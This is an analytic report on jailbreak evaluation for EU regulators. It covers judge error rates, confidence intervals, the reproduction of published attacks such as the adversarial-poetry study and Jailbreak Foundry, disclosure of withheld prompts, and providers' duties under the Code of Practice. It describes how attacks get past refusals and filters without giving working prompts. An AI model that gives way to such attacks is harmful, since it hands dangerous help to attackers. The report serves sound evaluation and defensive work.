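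Researchers also need the judge's error rates for each model and attack separately. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives an observed rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives an observed rate of 60%. The first model therefore looks clearly safer, even though only the judge's error rates differ.

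Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's false positives will inflate the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would, with 50 independent responses per request, report success on 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Checking the judge on single responses is therefore not enough when the ASR counts a request as a success if any of its responses is flagged.

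### Small tests and chance

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can give a result that is too high or too low by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced a test result. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to all 20 prompts in a test. If its true rate of unsafe responses were 83.2%, this would still happen about 2.5% of the time, because 0.832^20 is about 0.025. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 83.2% to 100%.

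| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 120 of 1,200 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

All 20 hand-written poems succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only two succeeded against GPT-5, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. None succeeded against GPT-5 nano, but the confidence interval for its attack success rate extends to 17%, so the poems do not establish that it is safer than GPT-5.

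Many researchers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which works for large samples. For two successes in 20 it gives an interval from −3% to 23%, and for 20 in 20 it gives no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a similar standard method produced intervals that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only 72% of the time with 15 questions.

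Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. For two successes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30%, so a regulator would reach the same conclusion with either interval.

These intervals assume the prompts are independent. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in the widely used AdvBench set ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others, so the 24 prompts provide less information than 24 unrelated ones would.

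A confidence interval also doesn't account for how researchers chose the prompts. If they write many prompts and keep the 20 that work best, the success rate will be high and the interval will look narrow. Bisconti and colleagues call their poems the "Top 20" in one table heading, which may mean they picked them from a larger set. If so, the intervals for those poems are a poor guide to how often a newly written one would work.

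### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two conditions are enough to make a comparison of two success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years with the old one. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response is the same mistake. The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to. Unsuitable prompts and uneven judge errors undermine this validity.

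Comparisons between studies rarely meet both conditions. In an early release of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19.8 percentage points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports an increase of 7.57 points. The new release uses different models, prompts, attacks and judging methods, so the smaller increase does not show that models have become much more robust. Three of the five large systems did better under attack than without it, which the researchers could not explain. For the three systems classed as "accessible", the increase was about 21 points, close to the earlier figure.

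A provider could also underestimate a problem by relying on one rate. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested many variants of two families of attacks. The most successful variant in each family failed on some prompts where other variants succeeded. If a provider defends only against the variant reported in a study, users may still break the model with a similar one.

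Chouldechova and colleagues exempt studies that only set out to show that a failure is possible. If such a study reports that a model gave one answer about a nerve agent, the main thing to check is whether that answer really was complete, correct and dangerous. Whether the researchers asked 20 questions or 2,000 doesn't matter much.

### From a judged success to harm

Most automated judges and most people cannot tell whether a dangerous answer is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They got models to refuse these questions, then used jailbreaks to overcome the refusals. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

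Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while one reduced it by as much as 92% in mathematics. An attack's success rate at getting past refusals did not predict how good the answers were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. A jailbreak paper that reports only how often models comply could therefore greatly exaggerate what an attacker would gain.

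Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost no less accuracy when jailbroken, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models do lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to the company's own models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Poor answers are therefore becoming less of a protection, especially in the capable models that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties are meant for.

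The study tested only Claude models and used harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous requests. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, to reflect what a determined attacker might do. A preliminary test of a few of the jailbreaks on a longer task, which the model had to carry out itself, found an average performance loss of 40%, so a jailbroken model that answers questions well may not do as well on more complicated work.

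Some harmful outputs, such as threatening letters and racist propaganda, can do damage even if they contain no accurate facts. For these, a judge that checks only whether the model wrote the text may be good enough.

For weapons and cyberattacks, even a correct answer adds little risk if the user could easily have found it elsewhere. Few jailbreak benchmarks test whether the user could have done so. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that the responses would be safe to publish. A high score on their benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model gives people something they could not get from a search engine.

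Measuring the added help requires experiments with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had novices solve biology problems relevant to biosecurity with either AI models or the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they solved these problems on a computer, and laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people without laboratory experience attempted a real procedure with or without ChatGPT, but the pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

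In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If a model already gives people most of what they want, a new jailbreak may add little, and the larger problem is how the model responds without one. To measure a jailbreak's real effect, a study would need to compare what people can get with it to what they can get from ordinary use of the same model and from the internet.

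The provider's other safeguards may also stop an answer, as Anthropic argued after the poetry study. Zhu and colleagues tested this by sending 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models using each of 28 jailbreaks, then running the exchanges through the separate filter Anthropic uses in its products. The filter blocked nearly everything from most of the jailbreaks. But the strongest jailbreak got 92% to 100% of the requests past the filter, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

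With 25 requests, 92% means 23 successes, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 99%. Even the lower figure would be a serious failure. Anthropic's argument held for most of the attacks but failed for the one that a well-resourced attacker would choose, so an average over all 28 attacks would be a poor guide to the risk. Zhu and colleagues could discover this because they work for the company and were able to run its filter on every exchange. An outside researcher often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and may not know which filters were on when the model answered.

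## Repeating a jailbreak study when prompts are withheld and models change

Anyone checking the poetry study has to start without its poems, because Bisconti and colleagues kept them private. The companies have also released newer models since then.

Reproducing a jailbreak study means rerunning the same attack under the original conditions to see whether the reported result recurs. Replicating it means testing the same claim independently, with new prompts, judges or models. A regulator will usually also want to know whether the attack works on the model currently on sale. These checks can give different results. A reproduction may match the original result because it repeats the original mistake, and an attack that exposed a real flaw may fail on the current model because the provider has fixed it.

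### Rebuilding thirty published attacks

Engineers normally rebuild each new attack by hand, so benchmarks often add it weeks or months after publication. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents instead. One agent read the attack's paper and wrote a specification, another turned the specification into code, and a third compared the two line by line and sent the code back for correction. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. They could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight.

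The researchers then ran each attack, matching the conditions in its paper as closely as they could. They chose one result per paper, usually one against OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and used the same benchmark, settings and judge. On average, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.26 percentage points higher than published.

That average understates the differences, because results that are too high cancel out results that are too low. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points when the sign is ignored. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten. This is close enough for a regulator to decide whether an attack works at all, but not to rank two attacks whose published rates differ by a few points.

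The procedure also favoured higher success rates. When a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the rate in its paper, a longer-running agent looked for and repaired faults in the code, and the researchers kept the repair unless it lowered the rate. This reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. The researchers did not do the same for attacks that scored too high. Without the repairs, the overall average would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published rates. The largest overshoot, of 20 points, came partly from more reliable retries in the rebuilt version, which is therefore more an improved attack than a faithful copy.

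Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both from the papers alone and with the original code. Access to the code raised the average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%, compared with 77.0% in the papers. One attack gained 48.6 points. The sample was not random, since the researchers chose some of the attacks because their rebuilt versions had far exceeded the published rates. Still, a checker who has only the paper can easily get a low rate because of a missing default setting or a different rule for retries, and then blame the original authors.

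Close agreement also doesn't show that the published rates were valid. A judge that counted empty answers as successes the first time will probably do so again. For the three papers that had used human judges, the researchers used GPT-4o instead. The new rates came within six points of the human ones, which is mildly reassuring, but two judges can reach the same total while flagging different responses.

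### Testing the claim with new prompts

Another team could replicate the poetry study without the original poems. Bisconti and colleagues' main hypothesis is that harmful requests succeed more often in verse than in equivalent prose, and they predicted that this would hold for every provider's models. The new team could take a different set of harmful requests, have a model other than DeepSeek-R1 turn them into verse, and use judges that are not among the models tested. It could also reword the requests in unusual prose, a comparison the original study lacked.

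If the attack success rate rose sharply again with new poems, that would be stronger support than getting 62% again from the same 20 poems, because nobody could suspect the new team of inheriting a hand-picked set. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the new poems might be worse at disguising the request.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, by João Queiroz of the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, critiques the Italian study and proposes further work. It is not even a partial replication, because Queiroz sent no prompts to any model. Some of the objections are familiar, such as the study's reliance on AI judges and its failure to isolate what verse contributes. Queiroz also objects that the researchers tested only English and Italian, and that the study gives no results by model, though its January 2026 version does.

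Queiroz proposes a test in Portuguese that would vary metre and rhythm systematically, and also suggests trying experimental prose. Both ideas are sensible, but neither has been carried out, so there is no evidence either way about Portuguese. All the figures in Queiroz's paper come from the poetry study, so a regulator who counted the paper as a second confirmation would be counting that study twice. Queiroz wrote that the effect "still lacks fine-grained analysis and independent replication". The 2026 benchmark by Galisai and colleagues isn't independent either, because it came from the same laboratory as the poetry study.

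### When the model has changed

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, this time with one benchmark and one judge. The average ASR was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 94% of the time. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average, 9.1%, but one attack worked on it 82% of the time. A result on an old model is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will work or fail on its successor, so someone has to run the attack again.

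A commercial model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for all users, trained a new filter, and restored the model on 1 July. The filter now blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

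Anthropic did not dispute that the technique had worked, but argued that weaker models could do the same things and that the risk was small. Anyone who tried the technique in July would almost certainly have failed, and might have concluded that Amazon's researchers were wrong if they didn't know about the new filter. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A researcher whose script ignored the notice would score the wrong model's answers.

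A failed repeat can therefore have several causes, and different checks are needed to tell them apart.

| Possible cause of a failed repeat | How to check |
|---|---|
| The original researchers or their judge made a mistake | Have people score the saved responses again |
| The repeat left out a detail of the attack | Compare it with the original code, or try it first on an open-weight model where the result is known |
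| Chance | Use more prompts and more attempts |
| The provider blocked the published technique | Try new prompts from the same attack class, and test the earlier safeguards if the provider kept them |
| The provider changed or withdrew the model | Test the dated version named in the paper, if it still exists |

Chance matters most when the original attack success rate was low. GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to two of the 20 hand-written poems. If each poem had a 10% chance of getting an unsafe response, a repeat would produce none about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so that result would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to all 20, so a repeat with none would mean that something had changed or that one of the two tests had gone wrong.

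New prompts from the same attack class are especially informative. If the published prompts fail but new ones work, the provider has probably made a narrow patch, and users face much the same risk as before. If both sets fail, the provider may have fixed the underlying weakness, or there may never have been one. Determining which is true requires the old version of the model or the saved responses.

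Open-weight models largely avoid the problem, since anyone who has kept a copy can test the same model years later. With closed models, anyone repeating a study depends on the provider to keep old versions and let others use them. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had such access for Fable 5 and tested both the old safeguards and the new ones.

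Repeating a jailbreak study gives a regulator different evidence depending on which version of the model is tested. If the jailbreak fails on the current version, that is good news for current users, but it is very weak evidence about whether the provider tested the model properly before release.

### Withheld prompts

Researchers who publish a working attack make it available to people who would use it. If they withhold the prompts, outsiders cannot check whether a poem asked for what the researchers say it did, or whether the prompts were a fair sample. This tension, which has no complete solution, is one Queiroz notes in the poetry study.

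Secrecy protects against some attacks more than others. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, rebuilding five attacks without the original code lowered their average ASR by about 20 points. Withholding code would hinder a criminal working from the paper as much as an honest checker, but even the weakened attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Fang and colleagues accept that their tool could make known attacks easier to misuse. Anyone who has read a headline about the poetry study knows its method, so withholding the prompts protects only the particular poems. The case for secrecy is stronger when a technique is complicated and few people could work it out for themselves.

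One remedy is to give the full material in confidence to an authority, which can then run the exact prompts without releasing them, but everyone else has to trust its conclusions. After the US government acted on the Amazon report, Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris said that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. Her review was hardly neutral, since Anthropic had chosen her, but it shows why an authority should let at least one qualified outsider see the evidence before it acts.

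In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, researchers tell the provider first and give it time to respond before they publish. Bisconti and colleagues say they warned every company before publishing. For Fable 5, Anthropic has since opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It has also drafted a severity scale, on which a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is already public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating.

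Disclosure to one company at a time works poorly when the same attack affects many. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and a shared body to pass them to every provider concerned. That would have suited the poetry study, which covered nine providers. But coordinated disclosure makes later checking harder, because a flaw that a provider fixes before publication can no longer be reproduced. Providers could avoid this by keeping the vulnerable version available to a trusted tester, as Anthropic did with CAISI.

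Providers' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and researchers who try to repeat a jailbreak study risk losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. Although this promise would do little for exact reproduction, it would help replication more than any other available measure, because a second team could write its own prompts instead of asking for the originals.

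Reporting standards are the easiest remedy. STREAM, published in 2025, lists what AI companies should disclose about their tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Much of it also applies to academic jailbreak papers, though it was not designed for them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a checklist for all its authors, reprinted in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025). It does not require them to release code or data, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results", even for closed models. A regulator can use such standards to find what a paper leaves out, but not to check whether its claims are true.

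For a dangerous attack on a closed model, the most useful combination of these remedies is probably a public description of the method, confidential access to the prompts for one independent tester, and a preserved copy of the tested model. Legal protection would then let other teams test the broader claim with their own prompts.

### Who should repeat the study

The provider is the obvious party to repeat the study first, because it has the old versions, knows which filters were on, and can often run the attack within hours. But it also has the most to lose from confirming the result. Providers also test their rivals' models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded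 Claude models. All five authors were writing for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their result may be correct, but someone who does not sell a competing product needs to confirm it.

Academics have less of a commercial stake, and tools like Jailbreak Foundry have made repeating jailbreak studies much easier. But academics usually have only the access that customers get, and journals and conferences tend to favor new attacks over repeats of old ones. Industry bodies do some of this work. MLCommons, for example, reruns widely known jailbreaks in its benchmark.

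Paid evaluators can get better access, which under the Code can include versions of a model with fewer safeguards. But they often depend on the companies they evaluate for their next contract. It would help if someone other than the provider picked the evaluator, or if the contract let the evaluator publish an unwelcome result.

Government institutes can combine deep access with independence from the companies. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute access to unreleased versions of its safeguards and to models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off individual protections during testing so the institute could examine the parts separately. With this access, a tester can tell which layer produced a refusal.

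A government can run known jailbreaks itself. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has assessed a series of Chinese models. In its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts, according to the trade publication GovConExec. The newest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments is GLM-5.3. That assessment, published on 17 September 2026, deals with the model's cyber capabilities.

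CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers the previous version, describes the jailbreak test in detail. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. It sent them to each model first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Choosing the best jailbreak for each model reasonably imitates an attacker, who would do the same.

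GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the best jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer exploit-development tasks whose requests contained nothing openly malicious. A regulator who checked only whether known jailbreaks still worked would have missed this larger weakness.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it warns that the developer's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards. To check that its copy worked properly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics tests. Anyone repeating a jailbreak study could do the same. If they can't reproduce the published scores, their set-up is wrong, and a failed attack is not evidence against the original study.

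Government testers have interests too. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was "clear that American AI dominates". The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its tasks. These interests don't make its measurements wrong, but they are a reason for the EU not to treat the measurements as neutral when the centre compares American and Chinese models or clears an American one. CAISI also keeps its 30 requests private, so outsiders trying to check its results have the same problem as readers of the poetry study.

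Governments can reduce the influence of any one country's interests by testing together, as the British and American institutes did for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For a decision under EU law, it would be better still if the AI Office could choose a tester to repeat an attack after the provider has reported its own result. Two matching results are much stronger evidence if they come from parties with opposite interests, or if one comes from a party with no stake in the outcome, than if both come from the same laboratory.

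### What a paper must supply

The AI Act does not specify what a jailbreak paper must contain, and a regulator cannot reject a warning for being badly documented. It can, however, give more weight to a paper that others can check. The paper by Bisconti and colleagues would meet only part of the minimum below, not least because outsiders have neither the prompts nor the responses.

To be checkable, a paper should supply at least:

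- the exact version of each model, the dates of the tests, and whether the researchers used the company's app, its programming interface or their own copy
- the settings, including any standing instructions to the model, the temperature, the number of attempts per request and the rule for retries
- any filters known to be on, and any change the provider made during or after the tests
- the prompts, or, if they are too dangerous to publish, an account of how the researchers wrote and selected them, how many they discarded, and who holds the full set and may test it
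- a digital fingerprint of any withheld file, so that a later checker can confirm that nobody has altered it
- results for the same requests without the attack
- the judge's exact version and instructions, with its error rates on a sample that people have labelled
- the outcome of every attempt at every request, and saved responses that a qualified checker can score again
- the code, with dangerous content removed if necessary
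- the date on which the researchers told each provider, and what it replied

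## What the Code of Practice requires of providers when a new attack is published

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.) sets out rules for models with systemic risk in its Safety and Security chapter. No measure in the chapter deals specifically with published jailbreaks, so when a paper describes a new one, the provider has to decide how much to do based on the general rules on monitoring, testing and reporting.

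A new attack has consequences under the Code mainly when it weakens the reasoning in one of two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk across all its models. In the Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office why the systemic risks of a particular model are acceptable.

| Duty | Where in the chapter | Does a single paper trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
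| Keep watch for relevant research | Measures 3.1, 3.5 and 9.1 | No, the duty is continuous |
| Run a quick test | Measure 1.2 | It may, depending on the provider's Framework |
| Reassess the Framework | Measure 1.3 | It may, if safeguards have become much less effective |
| Redo the full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | It may, if it undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
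| Bring in external evaluators | Appendix 3.5 | Only as part of a new full assessment |
| Restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards | Measure 4.2 | Only if the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be |
| Report a serious incident | Measures 9.2 and 9.3 | No, unless the model has contributed to actual harm |

### Who has to follow the chapter

Twenty-two companies have signed the chapter. Besides xAI and the six large signatories of the whole Code named earlier, the European Commission lists AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. In practice, the chapter affects only the few signatories that provide a model with systemic risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Meta are still not on the list.

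Companies that haven't signed the Code must show by other adequate means that they comply with Article 55. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs who led the drafting call the chapter "a way of complying". The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler concludes from these requests, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

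*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (GovAI, 2026) points out that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses those alternatives. If one of Meta's models carries systemic risk, for example, Meta would not have to write a Model Report, but it would still have to explain how it learns of new attacks, tests its safeguards against them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

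### How the paper reaches the provider

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market, partly to find out whether its Model Report needs an update. The measure lists methods such as bug bounties, watching public forums and supporting academic research. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method on it.

Measure 9.1 is firmer. Signatories "will" review other sources of information, such as research papers, to keep track of serious incidents. A provider that overlooked a widely reported jailbreak of its own model would therefore struggle to show that its monitoring was adequate.

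When a signatory lists the systemic risks its model might pose, it must consider information about similar models under Measure 2.1, so a paper can be relevant even if it did not test the signatory's own model. The signatory must also consider relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, so it could hardly ignore a paper that either body had sent it.

Providers may also be able to tell from their logs whether anyone is using the attack, which is evidence outside researchers lack. At a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, the Office discussed how such information about real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

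### Whether the paper concerns a systemic risk

Every signatory must assess the four systemic risks that the Code names, which include CBRN weapons and cyber offence. A paper about other content may still be relevant, because Appendix 1.1 gives further examples of risks for signatories to consider, including risks to privacy and public mental health, and risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".

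Signatories then have to work out which of these risks are systemic for their model. Under Appendix 1.2, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

Suppose a paper describes a jailbreak that gets a flagship model to write racist insults. Much weaker models can write them too, so the risk is hard to describe as specific to advanced capabilities, and the paper gives the provider no reason to update its Model Report. The provider may still have good reasons to fix the problem, and other laws may require it to. A jailbreak that got the same model to give expert help with a biological weapon would concern a risk that the report has to cover.

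Many studies, including the poetry study, mix the two kinds of content. A provider would do best to start with its model's responses to the prompts that clearly match a systemic risk.

An attack that a paper reports testing only on requests for insults may also work on requests for help with weapons, because the same refusal training or filter may protect against both. Before setting such a paper aside, a careful provider would try the technique on requests that concern a systemic risk. The Code does not expressly require this check, but it takes little work and could reveal a problem outside the paper's scope.

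### Whether the Model Report relies on the safeguard

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. The Framework describes the safeguards a model needs at each tier.

A provider can justify a model in two ways. It can argue that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help, in which case a jailbreak changes little, because bypassing a refusal doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Or it can accept that the model is capable enough and argue that the safeguards prevent misuse. A jailbreak that defeats those safeguards is then direct evidence against that justification.

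The second argument is becoming more common. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) states that developers increasingly rely on safeguards to limit this risk, and that there is no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards work.

The AI Office should be able to tell which argument a provider is making, because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. A large difference means the provider is relying heavily on its safeguards.

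One successful jailbreak may not undermine a provider's report. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the provider assumed that a few attacks would succeed, its margin can absorb one more. It would be harder to absorb an attack like the strongest jailbreak in the study by Zhu and colleagues, which usually got past Anthropic's filter, if the provider had assumed that its biology filter would stop nearly everything. The Code's only standard for the size of the margin is that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

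Providers may also reply that other safeguards would have blocked the answer. The Code accepts this kind of argument, since recital (b) says that risk assessment should include the software around the model. But the glossary defines "model" in this context to include all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including widely used ones and ones with few safeguards. A provider that filters answers in its app but not in its API therefore cannot use the app's filter to rebut a paper about the API.

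A provider might argue that rival models would give the same help. Some companies' frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let them change their safety approach if competitors release capable but possibly unsafe models. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### Testing the attack

The provider can begin with a quick test. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify in their Framework. The Code's examples include time, computing power and changes in user access, but not new attacks. A single paper therefore triggers a quick test only if the provider's Framework makes new attacks a trigger point, or if monitoring gives the provider reason to look more closely. These tests don't have to meet the chapter's full standards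 for evaluation, so a provider could rerun a published attack within hours.

A full risk assessment is much more demanding. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", such as red-teaming. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that providers already accept.

The Code leaves open whether a new attack becomes part of the state of the art on the day researchers publish it. On a literal reading it might, because a preprint can be at the forefront of research. But a technique that nobody has replicated is a weak basis for a general duty, and no institution decides when a method has become state of the art. A provider could probably defend leaving out one new variant, but it would be much harder to justify omitting a whole class of attacks that several teams had shown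 to work.

Appendix 3.1 also requires three kinds of rigour, which the glossary explains:

- Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. A provider can show it with large enough samples, controls for confounding factors, and repeated runs with different prompts and safeguards.
- External validity means that results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can show it by recording how the test differs from real use and by varying the test conditions.
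- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show it through independent reproduction, or by giving the AI Office enough material to check the work.

These standards apply to the provider's reply as well as to its original tests. For example, if the provider reran the attack with only 20 prompts and none succeeded, that would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

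The standards in Appendix 3.1 do not apply to academics, so a provider cannot dismiss a paper for falling short of them. The provider can sensibly use them, however, to judge how far to trust the result. For instance, the definition of internal validity mentions controls, and the poetry study had no control for unusual wording.

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, so that a test doesn't underestimate it. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in their risk scenarios. Once an attack is public and easy to copy, those actors can use it too. They can also try many times, so a provider that sends each request only once may be simulating a weaker attacker than its own scenario describes.

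Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. The breadth and depth of the tests must reflect how much the decision to accept the risk depends on those safeguards. Signatories must also take into account how far their safeguards "are or have been circumvented", which is the closest the chapter comes to a duty to consider a published jailbreak. In a full assessment, one credible paper about a safeguard that the provider relies on should be enough to trigger this requirement, though the provider still has to judge what the result means.

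To help others interpret the tests, Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what the test looked like, but they are too few to check the judge's accuracy. If a judge misclassified 20% of responses, five random samples would contain no errors about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The AI Office can ask for more samples and would have good reason to do so after a disputed jailbreak.

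### When the Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Reasonable grounds are less than proof, so a provider can't wait until several independent teams have confirmed an attack. But the damage to the justification must be material, which excludes most jailbreak papers.

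Two of the example grounds the measure lists for an update are especially relevant to jailbreaks. One is that a condition the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred. That measure requires the Model Report to name foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. A provider could write that its reasoning fails if a public jailbreak reliably gets past its biology filter. A single paper might then be enough to trigger an update, but only because the provider had chosen that condition.

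The other example covers developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". The poetry study's criticism of static benchmarks fits best here. That criticism would apply to a provider that had tested only plainly worded requests, but a provider that had already tested many styles of rewording might learn little from the paper. Whether an update is necessary therefore depends as much on the provider's earlier testing as on the paper.

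Measure 1.3 requires a provider to reassess its Framework when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or the provider's adherence to it, is materially undermined. One of the measure's examples is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". The examples in Measure 7.6 don't expressly mention safeguards that stop working. Both measures use the word "materially", which the chapter does not define.

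If the grounds exist, Measure 1.2 requires the provider to repeat the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It may reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

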